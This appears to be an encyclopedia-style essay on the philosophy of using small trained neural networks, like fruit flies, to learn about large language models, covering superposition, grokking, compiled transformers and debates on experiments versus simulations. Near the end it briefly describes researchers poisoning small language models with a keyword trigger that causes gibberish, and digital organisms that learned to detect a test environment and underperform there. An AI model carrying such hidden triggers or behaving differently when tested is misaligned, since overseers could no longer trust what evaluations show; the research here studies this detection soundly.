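# Small Trained Neural Networks as Real Instances, Compared with Biological Model Organisms

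## Small networks, large networks and the argument that links them

Researchers who want to know how large neural networks work often experiment on very small ones. A small trained network, or toy network, is a neural network made small enough to analyse fully and then trained, usually on invented data or a simple task. The large networks that researchers hope to learn about are ones with practical uses, above all the language models behind products such as ChatGPT. A small trained network is itself a neural network, unlike an equation that describes neural networks. Researchers have compared work on such networks to work on the fruit fly, which biologists study partly to learn about other animals.

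### Neural networks and how they learn

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes several input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For a whole layer the calculation is

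$$h = \phi(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the list of biases and $\phi$ the nonlinear function. The numbers in $h$ are the layer's activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and the usual measure of a network's size is how many of them it has.

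Training sets the parameters. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, characterise a deep learning system by four components: an architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule is some version of gradient descent:

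$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the size of the step.

A toy network with a single weight $w$, which multiplies its input, shows how training works. Its only training example has input 2 and desired output 6, and the loss is the squared error. If $w$ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the first step moves $w$ to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The second step moves $w$ to 2.28 and the loss drops to about 2.07. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3, where the error is zero, though no programmer entered that value. Real training adjusts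 all the parameters at once, starting from random values. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices, so the same training procedure produces different networks from different seeds.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a language model as a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most large language models are transformers, an architecture whose attention components let the network draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age* (2023) points out that predicting the next word requires a range of abilities. Completing "the capital of France is" takes factual knowledge, and completing a passage containing "not" takes some rudimentary logic. Developers usually train the model further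 to answer questions and follow instructions.

### Why anyone studies the small ones

The people who build a large model choose its architecture and learning rule, so they know both exactly. They can also record every weight, activation and gradient. Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to understanding is complexity, not opacity, because the four components interact in nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional ways. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg similarly compares the builders to a gardener who has watered a tomato plant and weeded around it but has no idea how it works.

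Mechanistic interpretability looks inside neural networks for mechanisms in the biological sense, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes as parts and activities whose organisation produces the behaviour in question. This is slow work in a model with billions of parameters. *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter on toy networks in neuroscience, gives 60,000 parameters for LeNet, an image-recognition network from 1998, and 70 billion for a 2024 version of the language model Llama 3. The AI company Anthropic has also published experiments on networks of 2 to 40 neurons.

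When a network is small, researchers can sometimes work out how it computes its answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained to do modular addition, which is addition on a loop, like adding hours on a clock. The loop had 113 positions, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as one would expect if it had only memorised part of the addition table. With further training it got the unseen sums right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The researchers then examined the parameters and intervened on them, and found that the network had gone beyond memorising. It in effect turned numbers into angles and added them with sines and cosines. A very similar network in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), for a loop of 97 positions,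 has about 220,000 parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama is about 300,000 times larger.

Cost is the other reason. A laboratory may be able to afford to train its largest model only once, so it cannot train it twenty times with one thing changed each time. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, then both working with Microsoft, avoided this problem by training language models of 1 million to 30 million parameters on about 2 million children's stories, which larger models had written for the purpose. Quanta Magazine reported that training the largest took no more than a day on four processors, compared with weeks on at least a thousand for a model like GPT-3.5. Eldan and Li could therefore compare many designs. They saw hints that networks with fewer but wider layers answered factual questions better, while networks with more but narrower layers kept better track of characters and plot. These TinyStories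 models are large for toy networks, and nobody has analysed them as completely as the modular-addition network, but the reasoning behind their use is the same.

### Object, target and projection

Eldan and Li found their result on wide and deep networks in the small networks they trained, and it may not hold in larger ones. Chandra Bhagavatula, a language model researcher quoted in the same article, found the result especially intriguing and thought it would be a really good one if others could replicate it in larger models. The object is the system researchers study, here a TinyStories network, and the target is the system they want to learn about, here a large language model. Projection is the inference that what they found in the object also holds in the target.

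The same gap exists in biology and medicine, where philosophers usually speak of extrapolation. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* discusses the philosopher Daniel Steel's account of extrapolation, which uses aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce, as its running example. Toxicologists can feed aflatoxins to rats and count the tumours, but the results show whether aflatoxins cause cancer in people only if rats and people are alike in the respects that matter.

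Rats and fruit flies are model organisms, species that biologists study intensively in the laboratory, often to learn about other species as well. Geneticists took up the classic example, the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, early in the twentieth century. Their early work dealt with basic biological processes and compared the fly with its close relatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) stresses that they did not at first treat it as a stand-in for animals in general. It came to serve as a model for other species only with the rise of molecular biology, from the 1950s. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health put it on an official list of model organisms for biomedical research, alongside the mouse, the zebrafish and a roundworm. So biologists had used the fly for decades, and had learned a good deal about other animals, before they generalized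 widely from it to other species.

### The fruit fly in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have openly borrowed the comparison with model organisms. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by some thirty researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues ask what the field's "Drosophila melanogaster" should be. They suggest two candidates that each meet some of the criteria for a good model organism: a transformer trained on modular addition, and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They also warn that work on toy models may not generalise. Ellie Pavlick, a language model researcher at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine that studying smaller models is like sequencing the fruit fly's genome instead of the human one. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its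 experiments on one small transformer and calls it a "model organism". Every quantity in the paper's theory can be observed in that transformer, but its predictions for production models have to rely on proxies.

The phrase "model organism" has other uses in AI, and an argument for one use may not apply to another. *On Model Organisms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes several, including studying a production language model to learn about language models in general and deliberately altering a model to see what the alteration does. In neuroscience, Toneva (2026) proposes in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that language models be used to learn about the human brain, arguing that they resemble a mouse or a fly more than a traditional computational model. Scientists write a traditional model's mechanisms by hand, whereas a trained network's mechanisms largely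 emerge in training and have to be discovered afterwards. Kästner and Crook reason similarly in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they recommend investigating complex AI systems as one would organisms.

This is a good reason to experiment on trained networks of any size. But it gives no reason to expect findings from a small network to hold in a large one, just as two organisms may both need dissection and still differ completely inside.

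### The argument in four steps

To get from small networks to large ones takes a further line of reasoning. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A small trained network is a real neural network.
2. It therefore belongs to the same kind as a large model.
3. A finding about one member of a kind is evidence about the other members, even before anyone knows how those others work.
4. Findings from small networks therefore project to large models as findings from fruit flies project to other animals.

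The first step has the clearest backing in the literature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data to study superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They reasoned that because these toy models are themselves simple ReLU networks, it is fair to say that neural networks show the properties they found "in at least some regimes". This conclusion claims only that the properties occur in some neural networks, so one real case is enough to establish it, just as one egg-laying platypus is enough to show that some mammals lay eggs.

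The platypus also shows that a real instance can be a poor guide to the rest of its kind. It is as real a mammal as any other, but a zoologist who concluded from it that mammals in general lay eggs would be wrong about nearly all of them. Elhage and colleagues go on to say, in the same sentence, that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", where "real" evidently means in practical use. They assert the first step and something close to the second, but not the fourth.

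A network belongs to several kinds at once, and how much the second step establishes depends on which kind is meant. The networks in the following table all learn by gradient descent, but they differ greatly in the other components that Simon and colleagues list.

| Network | Architecture | Data | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition toy network | A handful of dimensions followed by a ReLU | Invented features, each rarely present | Reproduce the input |
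| Modular-addition network | One-layer transformer | Pairs of numbers | Give the sum on a loop |
| TinyStories network | Transformer, 1 to 30 million parameters | About 2 million machine-written stories | Predict the next word |
| Large language model | Transformer, billions of parameters | Text from across the internet | Predict the next word, then follow instructions |

All four are neural networks, three are transformers, and only the last two are language models. Neural networks are the broadest of these kinds, and their members have the least in common. Choosing a narrower kind would let the second step support a stronger conclusion, but it would exclude the simplest networks, which researchers understand best.

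The argument depends mostly on its third step, especially that step's last clause. The "extrapolator's circle" in Trott's title is Steel's name for a problem with projection. To know that an object is a good guide to a target, one seems to need to know how the target works, and anyone who knew that would have little use for the object. If membership in a kind were evidence by itself, researchers could avoid the circle by projecting to a large model without first learning how it works. But biologists do not usually rely on membership alone. *Model Organisms*, a 2020 book by Ankeny and Leonelli on the philosophy of these species, describes the practice of treating an organism as a sample of a larger class, and that class consists of species that share many traits because they are related by descent. A modular-addition network and a large language model did not inherit their weights from a common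 ancestor.

The fourth step claims only that small networks are as useful as fruit flies, whose usefulness varies from trait to trait. Pavlick qualified the genome comparison by saying that mouse models of vision may be very good proxies for human vision, but that it is much less obvious that mouse models of depression are good models of human depression. The mouse and its relation to humans are the same in both cases, so the difference depends on the trait being studied.

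## What makes a small trained network an instance and not a description

The first step of the argument, that a small trained network is a real neural network, needs testing even though it sounds obvious, because researchers also try to understand large networks with calculations on paper, simpler programs that imitate them, and networks with hand-written weights. Separating what its makers chose from what training produced helps show how a small trained network differs from these. Two well-known examples, the superposition network and the modular-addition network, are simple enough for this.

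### The superposition network

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In a language model, one feature might be that the current word refers to Martin Luther King. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so the researchers invented their own features. Their input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

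The network squeezes the $n$ numbers into a shorter list of $m$ hidden numbers and then reconstructs the originals from it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ belongs to one feature and gives the direction in which that feature pushes the hidden numbers. The second step reads the features back out with the same table turned on its side, $W^T$, then adds a bias for each feature and sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce a weighted squared error:

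$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ fixes how much an error on feature $i$ counts. The researchers chose these values too.

Features whose directions are at right angles do not affect each other's outputs. With more features than hidden numbers, the directions cannot all be at right angles. When two overlap, activity in one feature changes the output for the other, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Without the ReLU, interference always adds more to the loss than representing extra features removes, so the best such a network can do is store the $m$ most important features and drop the rest. The ReLU reduces the loss from overlap by removing negative interference. Sparsity reduces it further, because features that are rarely active are even more rarely active together.

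One of these networks, with 20 features and 5 hidden numbers, has only 100 weights and 20 biases. In a network with five features of differing importance and two hidden numbers, each feature can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. When the features were always active, training put the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In a larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden numbers, training arranged the features into opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

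Nobody had specified these shapes. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry was at least partly specific to their set-up, but they were more confident that superposition would turn up elsewhere (a later section covers large models). Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a safety research group, repeated the main experiments. The Redwood team also found that the conditions for superposition look quite different when another nonlinear function replaces the ReLU. Theorists still work on the same equations. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies how the data and the number of hidden numbers affect whether the best solution stores all of the features in overlapping directions or only some of them.

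### Two features and one hidden number

The smallest version of the network has two features and one hidden number, and is simple enough to work out on paper. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability $p = 1 - S$. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1.

One solution stores both features in opposite directions. It sets $W = (1, -1)$ and leaves the biases at zero, so the hidden number is $x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the hidden number is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. If only the second is active, at 0.5, the hidden number is −0.5 and the outputs are 0 and 0.5, right again. Errors arise only when both are active. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5, the hidden number is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each output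 is too low by 0.5, the smaller of the two inputs. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6. There are two outputs, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the average loss is

$$p^2 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

The other solution stores the first feature perfectly and gives up on the second. It sets $W = (1, 0)$ and uses the bias to output the second feature's average, $p/2$, every time. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, which is its average square minus the square of its average:

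$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss with both stored in opposite directions | Loss with one stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.083 |

Storing both features is about nine times better when they are active a tenth of the time, but four times worse when they are always active. The two losses are equal at $p = 4/7$, so storing both is better whenever features are active less than about 57% of the time.

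This short calculation already shows the main lesson of the superposition network, that sparse features make overlap worthwhile. The calculation can be done by hand, without training a network, so why train one?

### What training adds

The calculation compares two solutions that a person thought of. It doesn't show whether a network trained by gradient descent from random weights would arrive at either of them. Even the best available solution may be one that gradient descent rarely finds.

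Elhage and colleagues calculated the losses of three solutions for a network with two features and one hidden number: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, and storing both in opposite directions. They then trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. Both the calculation and the trained networks showed an abrupt switch from one solution to another as sparsity and relative importance changed. This is evidence that gradient descent can reach the solutions with the lowest calculated loss.

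Elhage and colleagues found gradient descent "really challenging" with two hidden numbers, so to get clean results they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For a variant with a second ReLU, they trained 1,000 networks for each one they displayed. Networks selected this way are good evidence of what the best solution looks like, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary training run produces. The researchers do report that the typical solutions were often similar to the best ones. Still, the builders of a large model may be able to afford only one training run, so they can't choose the best of several.

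A trained network still needs analysis. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the biases, and found a solution that the original team had not listed. It gives both features the same direction, with weights of about 0.71, so that the network outputs the average of the two for each. If the features are equally important, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, compared with $p/3$ for storing a single feature without a bias. Averaging is therefore always better than storing one feature, and it is also better than using opposite directions when the features are active often enough. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could be a solution for uncorrelated features. A trained network can therefore have possible solutions that its makers did not foresee, and McGrath found this one by calculation.

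### The modular-addition network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed the transformer that learns to add on a loop of 113 numbers. Its single layer has four attention components and 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, using weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Grokking, the delayed improvement on unseen sums, came after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

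Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm behind this from the weights and activations. It has three steps:

1. The network turns each number $a$ into the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs into those of the summed angle, using identities from school trigonometry. To get the cosine of the sum, for example, it multiplies the two cosines together and subtracts the product of the two sines.
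3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score made up of terms of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

For 100 plus 50 the right answer is 37, and $100 + 50 - 37$ is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so each cosine is exactly 1. A single frequency would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, for instance, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores well at all of them. At frequency 35, for example, 45 scores −0.99.

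To check this account, Nanda and colleagues altered the network. Its performance got much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its outputs, but removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. These results are strong evidence that the network computes its answers this way, although the researchers had trained it only on pairs of numbers and their sums, without any trigonometry.

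They could also follow the algorithm as it formed. The network memorised for about the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric algorithm grew alongside the memorised answers, but performance on unseen sums did not visibly improve. It jumped only when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. The delay depended on the researchers' choices. Without weight decay or some similar pressure towards small weights, the network never generalised. With enough training data, it learned seen and unseen sums together, without a delay.

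The task alone does not determine the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later experiments in which other training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. The algorithm can also be hard to identify after training. Earlier analysts of networks trained on modular multiplication found a clutter of frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the clutter to their mathematical tool, which suits addition. A tool suited to multiplication reveals that the network multiplies by adding exponents, much as one multiplies $3^2$ by $3^3$ to get $3^5$. A description contains only what its author put into it or what follows from that, but the makers of these networks had to discover the methods inside them, and their first attempts with multiplication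 misled them.

### Networks as models of something else

Researchers trained and studied the modular-addition network to learn about networks, not addition. Scientists much more commonly use neural networks to learn about something else. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan discusses a network whose target is the skin. It classifies photographs of skin lesions and is reportedly better than dermatologists at identifying melanoma, a skin cancer. Sullivan argues that such networks work like the "toy models" of social science and physics, which are simple and highly idealised. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, in which pieces move to other squares if too few of their neighbours are like them. The model shows how weak individual preferences can produce a segregated city, even though the board doesn't resemble any city.

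"Toy model" can therefore mean a simplified representation of something else or a small instance of the thing itself, and the two are easy to confuse. Schelling's pieces stand for residents, so his board supports conclusions about cities only through an interpretation that links the two. The superposition network is a ReLU network without any such interpretation. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, doubts that standard networks represent the world in the way Sullivan proposes. He adds that interpretability methods mainly explain the network's own activity and need not explain what it makes predictions about. That is a shortcoming for someone who wants to understand skin cancer, but not for someone who wants to understand networks, because the network's own activity is then the subject. The melanoma classifier is a real network whether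 Sullivan or Kieval is right about representation.

### From a calculation to a language model

The following table arranges six ways of studying networks, starting with the one in which people specify the most.

| Case | What is real | What its makers stipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature calculation | The mathematics | Data, task and weights |
| Decision tree fitted to a network | The network's outputs, which the tree copies | That a short list of questions can stand in for the network |
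| Transformer compiled from a program | The architecture and the computation | Every weight |
| Superposition network | Gradient descent and the weights it produced | The features, their sparsity and their importance |
| Modular-addition network | The training, the weights and the arithmetic | The task and the share of sums used in training |
| Small language model trained on real text | The training, the weights and the text | The model's size and the selection of text |

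A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez examines trees that researchers fit to the outputs of a more complicated model to give people without technical training a rough idea of how it behaves. One such tree sorts patients into high and low risk of diabetes. It approximates a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, but the method also works for neural networks. Páez points out that the tree need not share any structure with the model it approximates, or even use the same features, and that many different trees may approximate that model equally well.

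A tree like this is a description, most clearly because it is wrong whenever it disagrees with the model it imitates. If the superposition network behaves differently from GPT-2, it may be a poor guide to GPT-2, but neither network is wrong, because the superposition network is an instance of a network and not a description of GPT-2.

An object can be both an instance and a description. Páez mentions researchers who compressed a deep network into a shallow one trained to imitate it. The shallow network is as real as any other, but it is also an attempt to copy the deep one, which it can do well or badly. Whether a network is a description depends on what people made it for and how they use it, so inspecting its weights can't show whether it is one.

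The compiled transformer is a harder case for the first step of the argument. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program works out, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The result is formally a transformer. It takes tokens, runs them through attention and neurons, and produces the right answer. If being a real neural network were all that mattered, it would be as much an instance as the modular-addition network is.

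A trained network can be evidence of what training produces in a way that a transformer compiled from a program cannot. Lindner and colleagues say that their compiled transformers are "not necessarily realistic", though training could in principle arrive at such weights. They also took a transformer compiled from a sorting program, froze its layers, and used gradient descent to train only a compression of the space through which the layers communicate. The compressed version still sorted almost perfectly, but even this small amount of training meant that it no longer followed the program exactly. The program recorded the place each item should move to by switching on one of several numbers, while the compressed version seems to have recorded it as the size of a single number.

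*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026) compared written and trained weights within one architecture. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had written the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. The written network used 815 of its 20,486 weights, with a typical size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. A network of the same design that had learned by trial and error used nearly all its weights, with a typical size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. Two language models independently translated the written network back into a short program, which chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. The written network scored about 20 times higher than the trained one, although the trained one was probably a weak example of its type.

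| | Written by GPT-6 Astra | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights in use | 4% | Nearly all |
| Typical size of a weight in use | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

The architecture and the game were the same, so the difference comes from how the two networks got their weights. Goworek and colleagues accordingly say that the relevance of written networks to normally trained ones still needs to be established. The first step of the argument should therefore emphasize that the small network is trained, because gradient descent produced its weights and those of a large model, but not those of a compiled network. A single network can even have both kinds of weights. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes writing exact circuits into a language model that was already trained.

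The superposition network passes this stricter test, but its environment is invented. It really learns, somewhat as a rat does in a maze built by an experimenter, though the researchers supplied more than a maze because their data also describe something. Elhage and colleagues meant the input to stand for the activity of an imagined larger network with one neuron for every feature. They gave it the properties they believed real features have: most are rarely active, there are more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. They chose other details for convenience. For example, they call their choice of evenly spread values between 0 and 1 arbitrary, and mention other distributions that would have been just as natural.

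The trained networks are therefore direct evidence that gradient descent can produce a network that stores features in overlapping directions when the features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. They don't show that the features of real language are sparse, because the researchers imposed the sparsity themselves. Support for that comes from outside the experiment, for example from the observation that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

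The modular-addition network has an artificial task, but its data do not stand for anything else. The sums are real, and arithmetic determines whether the network's answers are right. Findings about the network need no assumption about what the features of language are like. But modular addition is much less relevant to what a language model learns than the invented features were meant to be.

Training a small language model on real text removes most of what is still artificial about the setup. Goworek and colleagues trained 190-million-parameter models on a sample from a large public text collection. These models learn the same task that large models are first trained on, from the same kind of text. The TinyStories models are slightly more artificial because other language models wrote their training stories.

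Realism makes a network harder to study, however. Elhage and colleagues note that they could study superposition in their networks because they knew what the features were, and nobody knows this for a network trained on real text. Goworek and colleagues got round this problem by adding an artificial behaviour to some of their models, which they poisoned so that a particular keyword would make them produce gibberish. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to find the poisoned model by reading the weights. When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 attempts but never identified the keyword. The researchers could tell that it had failed only because they had chosen the keyword themselves.

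## Does being made of the same stuff support an inference?

Training makes a small network a real instance of a neural network. The third step of the argument also requires that findings about one instance be evidence about others. Philosophers of science have debated a similar claim about laboratory experiments, which they contrast with computer simulations. *Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that approximates step by step how a mathematical model behaves, such as a model of a storm or a galaxy. Many scientists trust experiments more than simulations. A common explanation is that an experimenter works with the same stuff that exists outside the laboratory, while someone running a simulation works only with a computer.

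Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, uses the term "materiality thesis" for the claim that experiments support stronger inferences because object and target are made of the same stuff. Parke rejects this claim. But if it were true, and if small and large networks counted as the same stuff, it would support the third step.

### The case for shared material

In 2002, Francesco Guala developed an idea of Herbert Simon's into a version of the thesis. According to Guala, the object and target of an experiment correspond at a "deep, material" level, and the same material causes act in both. In a simulation the correspondence is only abstract and formal, so the simulation and its target follow the same pattern for different reasons.

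In *A tale of two methods*, Winsberg (2008) illustrates the contrast with two physicists who study how fluids interact at supersonic speeds. One sends a shock wave through a tank of fluid, and the other programs a computer with equations from fluid dynamics. Suppose both really want to learn about the jets of gas that form near black holes. The tank differs enormously from such a jet in size and composition, but it contains fluids with real densities and real viscosity. The computer contains silicon and wire, and it is informative about jets only if the physicist has chosen a good model and a good way of calculating with it.

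Guala used the contrast to distinguish two methods, and Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, uses it to compare their strength as evidence. A mathematical model of an economy represents economic life in a different medium, mostly equations. A laboratory experiment in economics reproduces a piece of economic life, because real people make real decisions in it, even if the rules are artificial. Morgan thinks this shared material makes inferences from the laboratory to the world "possible if not easy", and that inferences from a model are weaker because the model lacks it.

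The classic example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. Chamberlin gave each buyer a card with the highest price they could pay and each seller a card with the lowest they could accept, then let them bargain. The average price was lower than standard theory predicted and the number of sales was higher, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. Morgan says that an experiment can confound people in this way, by producing results that existing theory cannot explain. In Morgan's view, a mathematical model can only surprise them, because its builder knows what went into it and can trace any result back to that.

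A small trained network fits neither description well. Its makers specify the architecture, the data and the learning rule completely, as the builder of a mathematical model would, but they still have to discover what method it has learned.

Parke doubts that surprise separates experiments from simulations. One surprising result came from Avida, a program in which self-copying "digital organisms" compete for computing resources. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a test environment and killed the mutants that had improved. The population kept adapting because the organisms had evolved to detect the test environment from its inputs and perform worse there, which kept them alive.

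Even if surprise did separate the two methods, it would help little with projection. Surprise depends on the object and on what people already know about it, so a network could surprise its makers and still be unlike every other network.

### Computers are material too

Wendy Parker objected in 2009 that a computer is itself a physical object, so simulations have material objects just as experiments do. She defines an experiment as an investigation in which someone intervenes on a system and observes how it changes. A meteorologist who simulates a storm puts a computer into a starting state and watches what follows. Parker describes this as an experiment where "the system intervened on is a programmed digital computer" (quoted in Beisbart 2017, *Are computer simulations experiments?*). She thinks the object needs to resemble the target in the respects that matter for the question, and a simulation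 sometimes does this better than an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the solar system, where a simulation that uses our best models of celestial motion represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment might.

Beisbart replies that people who run simulations don't normally observe the computer. Suppose an astronomer reads "1.2" on a printout as the surface temperature of a simulated star. The astronomer learns nothing about the state of the processor from this number. If a computing service assigned the job to a machine at random, the astronomer may not even know which machine ran it.

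Beisbart's objection is strong against simulations of stars, but it does not apply to network research. Beisbart requires an experimenter to intervene on a system and observe that same system in order to learn about it. Nanda and colleagues did this when they removed frequencies from the modular-addition network and observed what happened to its loss. The numbers they read were the network's own weights and activations, whereas a number in a star simulation may represent the star's temperature. The system they studied was the network, and they learned as little about the chip running it as an astronomer learns about the chip running a star simulation.

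Winsberg argues that nobody can manipulate a program without making physical changes in some machine that runs it. This answers the objection that a network is only a program, and that nobody can experiment on an abstraction. The idea of studying a computation for its own sake goes back at least to 1969, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon anticipated that people would run simulations to investigate the simulation process itself. The computation is then both the instrument and the subject.

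Winsberg shares Parker's doubts about the materiality thesis and adds a case in which object and target share their material. Engineers often use computers to simulate new silicon devices. The computer's processor is also silicon, and some of the same material causes act in both the processor and the device. But this has nothing to do with why the simulation works, since it would run equally well on a processor made of gallium arsenide, another semiconductor.

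The formal half of Guala's contrast also has a problem, because, as Winsberg argues, any two sufficiently complex things are formally identical in some ways and completely different in others. Calling two physical systems formally similar can only mean that our best models of them are similar. For example, physicists use fluids to learn about black holes because their equations for certain fluids resemble their equations for black holes. If either set of equations is wrong, the fluids and black holes may not resemble each other in that way.

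Guala's definition also makes it hard to know whether a study is an experiment. Galileo argued that a weight dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast, and that a weight dropped from a tower on a rotating earth would likewise land at the foot of the tower. A critic could have doubted that the same causes act in both cases. Winsberg points out that Galileo and the critic would then have disagreed about whether the ship study was an experiment or a simulation, and that they couldn't have settled this without first settling the question about the earth. This is the extrapolator's circle again. If an experiment's extra power depends on shared causes, researchers can't rely on it until they know the causes are shared.

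Winsberg proposes to distinguish simulations from experiments by why researchers trust the object they study. People who run simulations trust their principles for building models of the target. Experimenters often rely instead on believing that the object and target belong to the same kind. At least one later defence of experiments is based on shared kinds instead of shared material.

By this standard the superposition network is a hybrid. Elhage and colleagues modelled its sparse inputs on the features they expected in real networks, but they ran gradient descent itself instead of modelling what it does in a large network. Anyone who expects a similar outcome in a large network has to rely on the training procedure being the same. The modular-addition network has no modelled part, so inferences from it to large networks rest entirely on that shared procedure. Winsberg's distinction describes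 people's grounds for such inferences but doesn't establish that the grounds are good.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Two things can be made of the same stuff to different degrees. Parke points out that if sharing chemical elements were enough, almost any experiment in biology would qualify, because all living things consist largely of carbon, hydrogen and a few other elements. At the other extreme, the object studied is the target itself, as when ecologists study every member of a small population to learn about that population. A chemist who studies samples of uranium to learn about uranium comes close to this, since chemists have no finer classification that matters here. Mice and humans are less alike, since both are mammals but belong to different genera, though a real mouse is still closer in material to a human than to a plastic mouse.

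We would expect a defender of the materiality thesis to be able to place experiments on this rough scale. Parke tests this on a famous experiment in evolution. In February 1988 Richard Lenski's group used a single cell of the bacterium *E. coli* to found twelve genetically identical populations in identical flasks of growth medium. The group then let the populations evolve without choosing which bacteria would survive. By 2010 the bacteria had passed 50,000 generations.

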